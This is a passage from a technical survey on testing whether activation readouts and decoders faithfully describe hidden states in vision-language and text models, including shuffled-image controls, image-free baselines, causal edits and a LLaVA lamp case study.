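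A readout can pass one of these tests and fail another, because a description can depend on the hidden state and still be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checked a decoder's descriptions of a small text model, Pythia-160M. Without the paper's special training, 48% of the words in the descriptions counted as grounded in the activation, but only 6% were true of the text.

### Shuffled images

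To test the match, a researcher can compare how often readouts fit their own images with how often they fit other images:

$$\Delta = P(\text{fits its own image}) - P(\text{fits another image})$$

If a judge accepts 70% of readouts when they are paired with the right photographs and 45% when the photographs are shuffled, only 25 percentage points of the acceptance rate depend on the particular picture. Generic words such as "background", which the LatentLens judge sometimes accepted, would pass about equally often in both cases.

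The difficulty of the test depends on the other images. Pairing a readout from a photograph of a kitchen with a photograph of a beach tests little more than whether the readout captures the kind of scene. A photograph of another kitchen makes the test harder, and another patch of the original photograph tests whether the readout is specific to its location.

### How much a model can guess

Vision-language models can often answer questions about pictures they haven't received. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models on 960 multiple-choice questions, and they got 57–94% right with the image and 49–60% without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models across ten subject areas. For 46.1% of questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image, though this figure overstates what any single model can guess. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1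 to 77 percentage points, depending on the subject.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether models answer confidently when the image is missing. One question, for example, asks what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, without supplying an X-ray. GPT-5 then checks whether the response mentions the missing image or expresses any uncertainty. The paper's explanation for confident answers is that training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so the training loss doesn't penalise confidence in those cases.

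Leaving out the activation shows what a decoder would output without it, but a decoder trained only on the right hidden states may behave oddly simply because an empty slot is an unusual input. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests vision-language models with unrelated photographs as well as blank and noise images. The equivalent test for a decoder would use no vector, a random vector, and a vector from another photograph.

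A model that gives the same answer without the image may still have used the image when it had one, because it can reach the same answer either way. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore use such agreement only as a proxy for guessing. They labelled a response as a likely guess if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, then tried to predict the label from hidden states computed with the image present. A linear classifier was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, compared with 50% by chance. They found no such signal in the vision encoder or the connector.

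Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that some of these answers come from the question alone and that others come from a false internal representation of the image. They haven't tested this distinction causally. If it holds, a lens that returns "fracture" from a hidden state could be accurately reporting what the model represents, even though the X-ray shows no fracture.

### Do descriptions convey more than the input?

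For text, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* asked in 2025 whether decoders reveal anything about a model beyond what its input already gives away. The researchers tested Patchscopes and a LatentQA decoder on questions of fact, such as a country's currency. They compared both with an ordinary copy of the same language model that received the input text and the question but no hidden states. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact:

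| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

The decoders' scores therefore don't show that the decoders read the model's knowledge. In another test, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's hidden states, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. That Llama also averaged 64%, so recovering the input text is enough to explain the LatentQA decoder's score.

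To separate the decoder's knowledge from the target model's, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and fine-tuned only the target model on their biographies. The decoder received hidden states from text that gave a person's name. When the attributes followed the usual associations of the name, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and it named the person's original country more often than the one the target model had learned. With made-up names and attributes, it scored zero on everything.

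They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the decoder but not to the target model. A faithful decoder should then have scored zero, but this one answered 12–45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of this was probably luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version, but 45% is well above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten.

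The zero scores are harder to interpret. A decoder is unlikely to name a made-up food it has never encountered, even if the hidden state contains it. The hidden state of a name also may not contain the person's favourite food until the model needs it to answer a question. In the version with at most ten values, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states got only 18–38% right, so the information may have been hard to recover by any method.

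Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their activation oracles had not been trained on the invented facts, and the input contained only a name. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to about 14% with full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Shuffling removes the clues in the names, so the oracles seem to have recovered some of what the target model had learned. But training may also have taught the oracles to give short, likely answers, so a better baseline would be the same trained oracle given another person's hidden states. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions, so even their ability to use these facts depended on how the question was asked.

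*Current activation oracles are hard to use* shows why it is useful to run an oracle without activations as a control. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training seems to have weakened the model's tendency to refuse, so the oracle could answer correctly without using the hidden states.

The post also tests whether the oracle can detect differences in the hidden states when the words stay the same. It used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning both on complete problems and on problems with missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 cases. In another test, a weak "pirate" direction was added to the hidden states. The oracle detected it while the generated text was still nearly unchanged and a language model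 reading only that text detected no difference. Oracles can evidently detect some differences that don't appear in the words, but not reliably.

Another response is to let readers inspect the recovered text that an answer relies on. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from a hidden state, then have a separate frozen model answer questions from the reconstruction. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest earlier method.

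### Changing the hidden state

Even a faithful description may concern information that plays no part in the answer. A causal test changes the hidden state and checks whether the answer changes to match. If the readout is "dog" and the edit replaces it with "cat", one measure of the effect is

$$E = \log\frac{p'(\text{cat})}{p'(\text{dog})} - \log\frac{p(\text{cat})}{p(\text{dog})}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a word before the edit and $p'$ is the probability afterwards. If "dog" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and "cat" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, $E$ is about 3.2. The same edit with a random direction of equal length should have a much smaller effect. Otherwise, the answer may have changed only because the edit damaged the hidden state.

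If adding the "cat" direction changes the answer, the model can respond to that direction, but it may not have relied on it before. Removing the "dog" direction instead tests whether the model relied on it in this case. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that direction, or it may have used the same information from elsewhere.

### The lamp that wasn't there

A July 2026 LessWrong post that applies the Jacobian lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B compares a readout with the model's answers. LLaVA answered yes to "Is there a lamp in this image?" for all 39 photographs without a lamp. It also answered yes in all 39 cases when the object was present, so its answer gave no information about the picture.

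The hidden states at the image positions did distinguish the cases. The table gives the median rank of an object's name among the vocabulary's 32,000 word pieces, where a lower number means a stronger signal:

| Object | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the image | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

Both lenses give the same reading, so the finding reflects LLaVA rather than the Jacobian lens. At the position where the answer begins, the preference for "yes" started to rise around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. The curve was almost the same whether the object was present or absent.

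When LLaVA was instead asked which of two objects was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog, it chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials, which covered both orders of the options. This counts "Dalmatian" as correct for a dog, and the one error was calling a phone a car. The author concludes that the model had the visual evidence but that its bias towards "yes" overwhelmed it. A forced choice is also an easier task, because the model only has to pick the object with the stronger signal rather than decide how strong a signal must be to justify a "yes".

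To test whether the word directions affect the model's description, the author then exchanged the strengths of two of them, such as "dog" and "cat", at the image and prompt positions. A Dalmatian on grass became a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". Swapping "car" and "plane" added a plane and a sky to the description, but the white car remained. When a dog stood beside a cup, swapping the dog did not change the cup. Exchanging two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect.

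An exact exchange only produced a tie between the two objects. The answer flipped fully at 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength, which suggests that the two word directions hold only part of what LLaVA uses to identify an object. The edit also changed the prompt positions, so it doesn't isolate the role of the visual tokens. As with the ant that became an iPod, part of the effect may come from changing which noun the model passes to its answer.

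*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports related edits in several model families. Changing a concept inside a model could redirect answers that required multi-step reasoning, and the effect was generally stronger when the edit covered a set of related words rather than only the concept's name.

The lamp study also looked for words inside CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, which has no vocabulary of its own. It used a separate Jacobian lens for each encoder layer to link the encoder's hidden states to the language model's output. From about layer 10 of 24, the lenses could pick the right word from only 45 candidates, even for categories absent from the images used to fit them. The signal was much weaker than in the language model, and the lenses worked only after the study averaged all patches and subtracted each word's average score across images. The Jacobian lens did make a difference here, because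 projecting the same hidden states directly onto the vocabulary did no better than chance.

A single author did the study on one model, with 39 main images and 13 kinds of object. The author didn't test whether directions from the plain logit lens would work equally well for the swaps.

### When the information was there but the answer was wrong

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the hidden states contained evidence of both the object and the correct property. They found both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

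The probe makes mistakes too, so these figures could be too high or too low. To allow for this, the researchers made two altered versions of each image. In $X_-$, noise partly covers the object. In $X_+$, the surroundings are blurred to make the object stand out. Let $M = 1$ if the probe finds the evidence and $M = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $\mu$ be the true share of errors where the evidence was present. Then, with all probabilities calculated over the errors only,

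$$1 - \frac{P(M(X)=0)}{P(M(X_-)=0)} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(M(X)=1)}{P(M(X_+)=1)}$$

The lower bound starts from the cases where the probe finds nothing. Some of them really lack the evidence, and these make up a share $1-\mu$ of all errors. Suppose the probe comes up empty on them at least as often as it does on the noisy images. Then

$$P(M(X)=0) \;\ge\; (1-\mu)\,P(M(X_-)=0)$$

and rearranging gives the left side of the bound. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. If it found nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions, the lower bound would be 1 − 0.156/0.69, or about 77%. The published lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

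These bounds depend on the assumption about the noisy images, which could fail if the probe relies on associations. For example, visual tokens that identify a banana might raise the rank of "yellow" even if they contain nothing about this banana's colour. The probe would then detect evidence that isn't there, perhaps more often than it does when noise obscures the banana as well. The probe also uses the object's location, which the model must infer.

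As a causal check, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text positions to the object's visual tokens at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two groups of errors supports the diagnosis, but most errors remained even where the evidence seemed to be present, so increasing attention to the object's tokens was usually not enough. Some of the corrections in the other group may be luck, since the questions about shape had only five possible answers.

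### When the question comes before the image

Both models in that study received the image before the question, so the causal mask kept the question from affecting the visual tokens. In the lamp study, the question came first, so naming an absent object in it could raise that object's median rank from 430 to 111.

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B pictures of coloured shapes after questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" A linear classifier could predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. In Qwen, the classifier's accuracy began near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the researchers removed the question or replaced it with a description of all the objects or of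 objects that weren't there, so mentioning an object wasn't enough to produce the effect.

To test whether the model uses the mark, the researchers took an object's visual tokens when the question was about it, subtracted its visual tokens when the question wasn't, and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting direction to the tokens of a shape that wasn't green could make Qwen count it as green. Such edits changed about 60% of previously correct counts and nearly all answers on the yes/no and spatial tasks, consistently more than random directions of the same length did. Directions found on the coloured shapes also worked on 100 ordinary photographs.

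The question also affected how strongly the visual tokens represented an object's properties. A prompt to focus on shape strengthened the component for the object's shape much more than the one for its colour, and a prompt about colour did the reverse. When Song and colleagues asked where one object was relative to another, the components for the first object's colour and shape became stronger in the late layers. Freezing that object's visual tokens partway through reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the other object's properties. The evidence comes mostly from simple artificial images, and the researchers measured these changes only for shape and colour.

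When the question comes first, a readout meant to explain a particular answer should use visual tokens from the run that produced it. But a word in that readout may come from the question instead of the picture. A researcher can check this by keeping the question and changing the image. If "lamp" ranks just as high for a photograph of an empty beach, the readout is not evidence that the original picture contains a lamp. A second control is to mention the lamp without asking about it. The lamp study didn't include that comparison, so it's unclear whether the rise from rank 430 to rank 111 came from asking about the lamp or merely from mentioning it.
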